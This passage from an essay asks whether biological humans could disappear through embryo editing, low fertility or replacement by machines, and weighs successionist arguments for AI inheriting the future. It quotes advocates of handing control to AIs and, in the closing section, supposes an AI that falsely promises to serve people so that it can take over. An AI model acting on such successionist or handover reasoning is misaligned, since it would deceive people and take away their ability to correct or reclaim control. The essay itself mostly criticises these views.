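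Editing an embryo would also affect later generations. The only known births from edited embryos came from experiments by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first in 2018 and went to prison for three years. About 70 countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American companies, Origin Genomics and Preventive, that hope to make the practice safe, although it is illegal in the United States.

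Embryo editing is improving. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University reported base editing in early embryos without detectable chromosome damage. According to *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026), the researchers still called clinical use premature. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes a study in *Nature* that changed every copy of a cholesterol gene in some embryos. The researchers also found unintended edits, rare chromosome damage and embryos whose cells carried different changes.

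None of these methods has yet produced a person who would not count as a biological human. Origin's founder, Cathy Tie, rules out enhancing traits such as intelligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Supporters of the gradual route answer that treatments tend to become enhancements. For example, an artificial eye might first restore sight and later add night vision.

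Treatment does not always lead to enhancement. An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, discusses the writer Michael Chorost, who received a cochlear implant after losing his hearing at 36. He was happy to hear more normally and did not complain that he couldn't hear the high notes that dogs hear. A shared idea of normal health can give people a reason to stop at treatment, but competition between parents gives them a reason to go further. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) criticises screening companies for adding to that pressure. But if every applicant to a university gained 7 IQ points, nobody's chance of admission would improve.

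### How fast a population shrinks

Low birth rates could end biological humans without any new technology. Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. The average is 4.4 in sub-Saharan Africa, 1.6 in the United States, 1.4 in the European Union and 1.0 in China.

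The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion people in 2084 and a fertility rate of 1.8 in 2100. A forecast in *The Lancet* that Dougan considers more realistic has a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064 and a fertility rate of 1.66 in 2100. Dougan himself expects a long-run rate of 1.35.

If fertility stays constant at F births per woman and a generation lasts G years, a population of N₀ people will after t years have shrunk to

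N₀ × (F/2.1)^(t/G).

The table uses 30-year generations and starts with eight billion people. It leaves out the decades in which a young population keeps growing after fertility falls.

| Births per woman | Change per generation | Years to halve | Years to fall to 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −14% | 135 | 2,650 |
| 1.66 | −21% | 88 | 1,730 |
| 1.35 | −36% | 47 | 920 |
| 1.0 | −52% | 28 | 550 |
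| 0.75 (South Korea in 2024) | −64% | 20 | 400 |

Dougan's own model gives similar results. At a fertility rate of 1.35, the population falls tenfold about every 151 years. He concludes that extinction is the only plausible outcome, but his evidence doesn't support this. He writes that fertility has fallen by 15 per cent each year since 2016, although a fall from 2.5 to 2.2 is only 12 per cent in total. He also claims that no advanced economy has reversed a decline in fertility. But fertility in the Czech Republic rose from 1.1 in 1999 to 1.8 in 2021 before falling again, and Israel, a rich country, still has nearly three births per woman.

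If medicine ended ageing and nobody died, even a population with 1.35 births per woman would keep growing slowly towards a limit, because each generation would add about 64 per cent as many people as the one before. But treatments that powerful might change people so much that they no longer counted as unmodified.

### Groups that keep growing

The larger problem with the extinction forecast is that it applies one average to everybody. Suppose couples in a community have six children and 85 per cent of the children stay. Each generation is then 2.55 times as large as the last (6 × 0.85 / 2), ignoring early deaths. With generations of 27 years, the community doubles every 20 years. The Amish have roughly these numbers.

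There were about 410,000 Amish in 2025, or one person in 20,000. If they kept doubling every 20 years while everyone else halved every 47 years, they would be half of humanity after about 200 years. The world population would fall to just under 800 million and then start to rise. This is not a forecast, but it shows how a small group that keeps growing could eventually reverse a global decline. Dougan accepts that the population might recover but says no evidence supports this. He expects any recovery to come from worsening living conditions and does not consider differences between groups.

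High fertility may not last, however. Bostrom cited Hutterite women as having nine children each, but they were having far fewer by the end of the twentieth century. Children who leave a traditional community usually adopt the habits of their new neighbours, and more of them might leave to join a richer machine economy. A recovery requires at least one group to keep both its high birth rate and its members.

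An unmodified community can last as long as enough of its children stay unmodified to replace their parents. If couples have six children, the community can lose nearly two-thirds of each generation to enhancement and still maintain its numbers. With two children per couple, it shrinks if anyone leaves. For unmodified humans to vanish entirely by choice, every unmodified community would have to fall below replacement and stay there, which is much harder to achieve than making modification popular.

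Edits could also spread to people who never chose them. If edited and unedited people had children together, some of their descendants would inherit the edits. A community that mostly married within itself, as the Amish do, would be less likely to acquire edits this way.

### What the Amish owe to their neighbours

The Amish have kept a distinct way of life in North America for about three centuries, showing that a minority can live beside a far more powerful society without joining it. Their communities judge technologies by whether they would weaken family and church life, and many allow diesel engines or shared telephones but forbid cars.

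They also depend heavily on outsiders. The United States defends them, and its laws make exceptions for them. In 1965, Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the national pension system, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school at about 14. Many no longer farm and instead work in construction or make furniture, largely for customers who are not Amish. They use modern hospitals too. In Pennsylvania, the Clinic for Special Children diagnoses and treats Amish children with inherited diseases that are unusually common among the Amish.

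An economy run by machines might not offer the same support. Machines could make cheaper furniture, and rising land prices could stop a growing community from buying more farms. The community could still live on the land it had, but only if it stopped doubling. The New Atlantis cites the journalist Joel Garreau's warning that people who choose to remain "Natural" should not expect much consideration from the "Enhanced".

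Parents who reject enhancement may still want to prevent a fatal disease in their children, so even a traditional community might accept some gene editing. If any edit counts as modification, unmodified humans could therefore disappear while people who live, look and think much as humans do now remain.

The Amish example is good evidence that people with their community's support will refuse powerful technology for generations, but it does little to show that an unmodified minority could survive without tolerant neighbours.

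### Extinction or continued history

Writers disagree about what to call a future in which everyone has changed without anyone being killed. divergentfractal calls it a "strange form of extinction". A person with a new heart is still human, and no later upgrade marks an obvious boundary, so "the last human may never die". Palaeontologists use the term pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into a different one.

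Gradual change can end something without a sharp boundary, and what comes after can be different from what came before but still connected to it. No particular day turns a child into an adult, yet children and adults are different, and an adult's history includes their childhood.

Kurzweil sees the change as a continuation, because he thinks people are essentially beings who go beyond their limits. By that standard, no descendant could stop being human by becoming more powerful. The standard is too loose, since even a machine with no human memories or relatives would count as human if it kept improving itself. James Hughes, a supporter of enhancement whom The New Atlantis criticises, proposes basing citizenship on personhood rather than humanity. That could protect altered people's rights without settling whether they were human.

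The New Atlantis objects to treating this as a matter of individual choice. People might choose each treatment freely without anyone choosing the end of unmodified humanity. Parents would also make the most lasting choices for their children. This is a strong objection to calling the overall result voluntary, but it does not show that it is extinction.

Much of the dispute is about what has to continue for humanity to survive. A family line and its culture might continue even if the human body did not. If extinction means that no living biological humans remain, the change counts as extinction even if everybody welcomed it. The later beings could still regard human history as their own, though they would have more reason to if they had edited genes and ordinary childhoods than if they had reached Moravec's fifth stage. If even one unmodified community survived, humanity would have divided,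 as Bernal expected, rather than gone extinct.

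## Whether the end of biological humans would be a catastrophe

Successionism is the view that machines replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. A few roboticists and AI researchers have defended it since the 1980s, and they began to draw much more attention from critics in 2025 and 2026. The two sides disagree about whether humans have any special claim to the future. Successionists also disagree among themselves about what may happen to people already alive.

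### What successionists propose

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, wrote that humanity would eventually produce "a worthy successor" or transform itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. Living people would have a comfortable place in this future, with pensions, the vote and the Earth to themselves. Anyone who wanted to exceed broad human limits would have to give up all three, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. Five years later, in his book *Robot*, he seemed more willing to see people go. He thought they should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

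Richard Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, described AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urged his audience to embrace it with courage and pride. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award in computer science for his work on programs that learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that humanity's successors might be augmented humans as well as AIs. He wanted any change to be voluntary. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good", but he told Patel that bad outcomes were possible.

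In *Martin Rees* and other episodes of his podcast, Daniel Faggella asks scientists and AI developers how to define and create a worthy successor to humanity. He defines one as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025.

The British philosopher Nick Land believes that capitalism will create a superintelligence and end the human species, according to an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê that Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises. Mind Matters (2026) quotes Lê's explanation that Land finds this prospect joyous and that people can contribute only by getting out of the way.

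Sutton's condition rules out killing people or forcing them to change. Faggella's definition concerns only the quality of the successor, so it would allow a worthy one to treat living people badly. Land gives their survival no weight. Critics sometimes ignore these differences. Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, attributes a wish for extinction to people the article describes as "pretty okay" with it. The article reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who called such people "cheerful apocalyptics".

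### Minds and the material they run on

If a machine could think and feel as a person does, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should make its life worth less. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in the 1970s that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism, because both treat an irrelevant biological difference as if it mattered. He was writing about animals, but successionists apply the same reasoning to machines. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for worrying about what digital minds might do to humans.

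According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually assert themselves as successors anyway. Moravec, by contrast, thought that people could keep even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving. It is doubtful that this would make the arrangement fair, since engineers could also build people's descendants to enjoy servitude.

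Treating machines as humans' moral equals does not by itself justify replacing humans with them. If what a mind is made of makes no moral difference, killing a person to make room for a machine is no better than killing one person to make room for another. Successionists, who favor such a replacement, need a further premise, such as that the machines would live better lives or that there would be many more of them.

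Someone who judges outcomes only by the amount of happiness they contain could approve of killing everybody, provided that enough happy machines followed. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left to live have about 320 billion years of life ahead of them, and a trillion machine minds would live through the same total in about four months. The philosopher Simon Knutsson presented this implication in *The World Destruction Argument* (2021) as a difficulty for utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Most people reject the same reasoning when it concerns a single victim, since they don't think someone may kill an unhappy neighbour and make up for it by having two happy children.

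There would also be little need to choose between machine minds and biological humans. On the estimates discussed earlier, keeping living people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that an expanding machine civilisation could reach. A strict utilitarian might still object, because that billionth could support far more machine minds than human ones. But anyone who thinks people have even a modest claim to go on living can favour keeping them alive, since nearly all the benefits of machine minds would still be available. The argument about silicon and neurons therefore supports creating conscious machines, or at least treating them well, but gives little reason to end biological humans.

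### Machines as descendants

Another argument is based on a comparison between machines and children. Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children", and parents usually want their children to flourish even if the children turn out stronger or cleverer than they are.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that AI systems can literally be our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, he says, a thing's descendants are the similar future things it causes to exist, with or without DNA. Humans have passed on behaviour through culture for hundreds of thousands of years, and AI systems now inherit as much of that culture as they can. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even when those are different from them. Hanson thinks people who fear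 AI are mistakenly treating it as a rival instead of a descendant.

His definition is too broad to settle how people should feel. He accepts that when a kicked pebble knocks others in the same direction, those movements are technically descendants too, and that a computer virus is a descendant of its author. He therefore adds that the descendants most worth indulging inherit more from their ancestors, need more support, do less harm to other descendants and are more likely to spread widely. By the third standard, an AI that displaced people's children would be a bad heir. A reader objected that people rarely care about descendants as such, and instead care about particular people and humanity.

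AI systems could also be both descendants and rivals of humans. If they might take over while humans are still alive, humans have a reason to be wary of them, even if the systems are their descendants.

Sutton is less insistent about the biology. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. Patel answered that even accepted kinship would not be enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He proposed giving AIs sound values, much as parents teach children to be honest without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said that people educate their children anyway.

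Patel's argument is stronger here. If no values are universal, nobody can assume that a more intelligent successor will arrive at good ones by itself, so its upbringing matters more. Sutton also told Patel that he was open to change because humanity's record is poor. Stewart calls this attitude "the lure of surrender", in which people tired of their responsibilities tell themselves that machines could hardly do worse. Machines could do much worse, for example by killing everyone. Patel made a similar point about the Russian Revolution, saying that someone who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what would replace him.

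The political scientist Charles Rubin questioned the family relationship itself in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003). The people he called "extinctionists" write about what "we" will become, but by their own account little of a present-day person would be left, so Rubin asked whom "we" referred to. Moravec, for example, admitted that a mind competing among machines would have to die "bit by bit", with its memories and interests ending up in an archive. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* finds the same problem in hopes for a future of trillions of years. Human bodies and minds have limits, so the beings who enjoyed most of that future might not be "us".

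Rubin also argued that people cannot judge whether a machine world would be better, because it would serve purposes they do not share. Similarly, a distant lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified by a modern city. This argument is a fair reason to doubt promises of machine paradise, but it doesn't show that a machine world would be worse, since few people think the ancestor's confusion counts against human civilisation.

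### A world with nobody in it

Many successionists accept the serious objection that if the successors were not conscious, nobody would be there to enjoy anything they achieved. Bostrom, whose scenario of outsourced minds ends this way, called such a society "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence*. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, thinks whether humans should give way depends on whether their successors are conscious. His interview with Faggella is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

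Stepping aside only for conscious machines would require a test for machine consciousness, and no such test is generally accepted. People infer that others are conscious from their similar behaviour, bodies and ancestry. With a machine, only the behaviour is left, and it is poor evidence. A language model learns from writing that includes people's descriptions of their feelings, so it could produce the same descriptions without feeling anything. Developers can also train it to deny having feelings, so its denials are no more informative.

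The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for consciousness in AI. Researchers would prevent an AI from learning anything about consciousness, then see whether it could grasp ideas such as a mind leaving its body. An AI that came up with such ideas unaided might have drawn on its own experience. But today's models have already been trained on many discussions of these ideas, and a conscious machine that was bad at philosophy could fail the test, as a baby would.

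Other researchers look for signs of consciousness in how an AI works internally. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 features that several scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a limited-capacity "workspace" that makes information available to the whole system. They concluded that no AI of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. They assumed that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Anyone who thinks it depends on the physical structure of the hardware, or on a living nervous system, will not accept that a machine is conscious just because it has all 14 features.

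Scientists can't yet say which theory of consciousness is correct for humans. A 2025 study in *Nature* tested two leading theories using brain recordings from 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. Until researchers know which theory is correct for people, who can report what they experience, they have little hope of determining whether machines experience anything.

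Being wrong about whether machines are conscious could be terrible either way. People might leave the future to machines that experience nothing, or they might mistreat an enormous number of conscious beings, which is Sutton's worry about slavery.

This uncertainty gives even a committed successionist a reason to wait. At the rate calculated earlier, a century's delay would put about one in every 55 million reachable galaxies out of reach. Suppose that successors built today would have a 50 per cent chance of being conscious. For someone who wanted as many conscious lives as possible, the delay would be worthwhile if a century of research raised that chance to 50.000001 per cent.

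Waiting also carries the risk that civilisation will collapse before it builds any successors. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year, a century's delay would lose about a tenth of the expected benefit. To compensate, research would have to raise the 50 per cent to more than 55, which is a modest gain for a hundred years of work. The case for hurrying therefore depends on a high risk of collapse, or on the belief that the problem of consciousness is insoluble.

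Consciousness alone would not make a successor worthy. A conscious machine might suffer constantly or care about nothing except extending its memory. Stewart holds that genuine ethics requires a biological nervous system, and compares a machine's apparent kindness to that of a psychopath, who can imitate empathy without feeling it. But psychopaths have nervous systems, so having one does not guarantee kindness. And people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Stewart's argument shows at most that machines might have unreliable values, which would be a serious problem even if ethics does not require a nervous system.

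### The people already alive

The most direct objection to succession is that killing the roughly eight billion people alive today would wrong each of them, whatever came afterwards. They have families and plans, and they don't want to die. This objection doesn't require any theory of what makes humanity special.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, has long criticised what Torres calls pro-extinctionism in the technology industry. *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres's history of the subject, draws much the same distinction as Bostrom between extinction with successors and extinction without them. Some writers use "humanity" to include any descendants people may have, even digital ones, which lets them promise to prevent human extinction without promising anything to people now alive.

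Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes a similar charge against the head of OpenAI. In a 2017 blog post, Altman guessed that people would either merge successfully with digital intelligence or be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. He told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain, and in 2018 he signed up with a company that hoped to preserve brains for this purpose. The article concludes that the merger, his best case, would also end the species.

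The article is right that a universal merger would leave no biological humans, but it is less convincing about what Altman intends for everybody. He also wrote that merging could take milder forms, including close friendship with a chatbot, and the article dismisses this because it doesn't sound like a true merger. Wanting to upload oneself is also different from wanting everyone to do it. His claim that any future without a merger will have conflict is a harder problem, because it implies that people who refused to merge would have nowhere safe to go.

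Sutton's demand that change be voluntary seems to deal with this objection, but it would require everyone's consent. One company could build a successor that affected everyone, so the consent of its staff and customers would not be enough. Nor would a majority vote, since most people think a majority has no right to vote a minority out of existence. If one person in a million refused to change, 8,000 people would remain, more than the 5,000 or so that some biologists recommend for a species to last. A succession that was voluntary for everyone would therefore probably not end biological humans, but leave a smaller population of them beside the machines, provided that the machines respected the refusals.

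Sutton also told Patel that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and that insisting the future develop in a particular way is somewhat aggressive. He recommended concentrating on local goals such as one's own family. But plans for a family assume that it will survive, and people who ask only to live in peace and have grandchildren aren't trying to control the universe.

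### Existing value and loyalty to humanity

Even if nobody suffered or died early, people might regret the end of their kind. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have a reason to keep anything valuable, not just to keep the total amount of value high. Someone who could replace a good painting with a slightly better one should hesitate if the first would be destroyed. Cohen did not treat this reason as absolute, because he did not want to preserve injustice. Applied to humanity, his argument implies that a successor would have to be more than a little better to justify the loss. The argument does not establish how much better, and a successionist who expects a civilisation a million times as valuable may think that it would easily justify the loss.

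The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggested that people already depend on having successors. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagined that everyone had become infertile but would live a normal lifespan. He thought many people would still lose interest in work such as medical research or long-term scholarship. Machine successors could preserve some of this motivation. A mathematician might be glad that machines would use her theorem. But a cancer researcher's work would not help successors who could not get cancer, and a folk singer might care a great deal whether humans or machines would sing the songs.

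The best-known defence of loyalty to humans is Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, after his death. Sutton asked Patel to set aside being human and take the point of view of the universe, from which the change from evolved to designed beings looks like a great advance. Williams argues that no such point of view exists. The universe does not care about anything, so it can't rank humans above or below machines. People value human beings because they are human themselves, and they don't need to believe that humans matter to anything beyond human concerns.

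Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who studied humanity and decided that their part of the universe would never improve until they removed humans. He thought the sensible question for a person to ask was "Which side are you on?", and that someone who joined the aliens because their argument was good would have misunderstood what ethics is for.

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to stop anyone from thinking about whether their own side is right. His reply is strong against loyalty as a reason for harming others, because a conscious machine that had done nothing wrong would have a claim to decent treatment however loyal people were to their own kind. The reply is much weaker against loyalty as a reason for refusing to die, because members of a persecuted minority can fight back without having to prove that they are better than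 their persecutors.

People can also be loyal to humanity without believing that machines should prefer humans. In the LessWrong discussion *There are two moral worldviews*, one participant says that he values his own family more than the reader's, but would find it strange to tell the reader to share that preference. Humans could defend humanity on these terms without claiming to be objectively more valuable than any possible replacement. But machines with similar loyalties would have just as much reason to take their own side, so appealing to loyalty cannot settle a conflict between them and humans.

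A reader of *Alignment and Succession*, a series on LessWrong, thought it illegitimate to rule out every form of successionism in advance, because if some specific quality makes human life valuable, another kind of being might have more of it. The reader also urged great care before any irreversible change. Williams could answer that people's attachment to one another doesn't depend on who has the most of some valuable quality, and that parents, for example, do not exchange a child for a more talented one.

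### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument for inevitability. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Each part is plausible, but all four must hold. If each had a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 66 per cent likely (0.9^4), and at 80 per cent each it would be about 41 per cent likely. Sutton thinks all four are sure to happen, and these figures only illustrate how confident he has to be in each part.

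The first part is the easiest to doubt. Countries can restrict a particular technology without agreeing about anything else. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. These examples are only partly reassuring, because AI is more profitable than nuclear weapons or cloning, its software is easier to copy, and a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough.

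Another argument concerns competition. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who claims that commitment to future machines has been the best predictor of any organisation's success in recent decades, whatever its original goal. The article also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who observes that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Her remark suggests that the pressure to continue is strong, but also that the people under it think a government could relieve it.

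The fourth part of Sutton's argument does not show that humans will go extinct. The most intelligent beings might gain power and leave people alive, as in the reserves described earlier. His conclusion would also hold if augmented humans took over. Proving that biological humans will disappear also requires the arguments about competition, costs and motives from previous sections, which are uncertain.

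Proof that succession will happen would not show that it is good. Everyone now alive will die, but that doesn't make murder harmless or medicine pointless. People can still affect when an inevitable event happens, who suffers from it and what comes afterwards. Rubin similarly argued that humanity can't count on lasting forever, but that nothing in the theory of evolution means it must commit suicide.

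According to an essay in The New Atlantis, books that promote a post-human future defend each enhancement as a free choice, but also warn that resistance is useless because somebody else will do it anyway. These claims are in tension because free choice makes each person responsible for the result, which nobody would be if it were inevitable. The essay adds that many developments considered inevitable in the twentieth century never happened.

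*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of successionism. People who work on AI or follow it closely find its progress exciting and its risks painful to think about. Believing that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable removes the discomfort, so such beliefs are likely to spread. This may well be true, but a comforting belief is not necessarily false, and the same method could explain away loyalty to humanity as a product of evolution. The explanation is therefore a better reason to check the successionists' arguments carefully than to dismiss them.

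### Killing, replacement and choice

Humanity could end because machines killed people, either directly or by taking the land that feeds them. It could also end because people lived out their lives and were replaced by machines instead of children. Or everyone might choose to become something else. The objections to humanity's end apply much more strongly to some of these cases than to others.

| Objection | Killing | Replacement without early deaths | Universal choice |
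|---|---|---|---|
| Living people lose their future | Yes, all of them | No, but their projects may lose their point | Only if the altered person is someone new |
| People have not consented | Yes | Depends on whether something pushed them into having fewer children | Not for adults who understood the choice; children are harder |
| The successors may not be conscious | Yes | Yes | Yes for uploads, much less for people with edited genes |
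| The successors may not share human values | Yes | Yes | Less at first, more with each change |
| Valuable human ways of life disappear | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Loyalty to humanity gives a reason to resist | Yes | Yes, for example by helping people to raise children | Doubtful, since people may regard their altered children as their own |

Every objection to the end of biological humans applies if they are killed, and no argument for succession comes close to overcoming all of them. The argument about silicon and neurons does not justify killing, and neither does the comparison with children, since parents do not normally accept being killed by their children.

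Whether replacement without early deaths would be a catastrophe depends far more on values. Someone who cares only about the interests of existing people, and thinks they would be content without children, might see little wrong with it. Someone who accepts Cohen's or Williams's reasoning would still see a great loss. The empty-world objection is strongest here because, if the successors felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover it.

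The end of biological humans would be easiest to accept if everyone freely chose it. The gradual changes described in the previous section might carry forward much of human life, but pressure from richer or faster neighbours could make them impossible to refuse in practice. People who took each step to avoid starvation would not have chosen the result in Sutton's sense.

### What surveys have asked

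Surveys have mostly measured how likely or frightening people find extinction, rather than whether they would accept successors. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. A 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable.

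The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. One group of about 1,300 estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5 per cent. In another question, about 2,700 respondents judged how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence would be, with human extinction given as the example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Respondents who would have welcomed worthy successors to humanity had no obvious way to express that view, so the survey can't show how many there were.

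Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how bad people think human extinction would be, in studies published in 2019 with a total of 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity, and one that killed everyone. Only about 23 per cent thought the difference in badness was greater between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying than between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying. The figure was about 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about 77 per cent when participants were told that humanity would otherwise have a long and extremely happy future.

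These answers suggest that many people see extinction as terrible mainly because of the deaths, and think about the lost future only when prompted. The studies did not mention machines, so they don't show whether people who care about a long and happy future would accept one that belonged to machines or insist that the happy beings be human. A survey could test this by describing conscious, kind successors and varying whether living people died, had no children or agreed to change.

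Experts who argue publicly about existential risk rarely debate whether human extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on one popular podcast, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree sharply about the danger, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. The guests were not a representative sample and often left their value judgements unstated, so the study can't show that successionism is rare among AI researchers.

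In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel called for a new humanism to oppose successionists before they win. The evidence that successionists are numerous is largely interviews, blog posts and stories about private conversations, which show that influential people hold such views but not how many do.

### Handing over control for people's benefit

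A related and disputed view is that AIs should govern and humans should flourish. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes this "handoverism", in which people give control to AIs that share their interests, from successionism, in which AIs take over and override human interests. He considers handoverism plausible and successionism very bad. In his view, a state exists to provide services such as order and redistribution, and people might reasonably automate it if machines did the job better.

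He also thinks humans may be more dangerous rulers than AI. If machines replaced the workers and soldiers who can now refuse to obey, a president or a few executives could take power permanently. A trustworthy AI with authority over the army might prevent this.

Other people in the field oppose handing control to AI or deny that they support it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, denies that AI developers have silently agreed on a handover, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems and by keeping the trustworthy ones ahead of the rest. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to do. Mowshowitz believes that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

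Alexander is right that a handover for people's benefit has a different aim from succession. If the AIs served human interests, biological humans could survive and live well. But the two could be hard to tell apart when people were deciding whether to hand over control, because an AI that meant to override them would have good reason to promise to serve them. People could correct a mistake only if they kept some way to take back control and the AI was willing to give it up.
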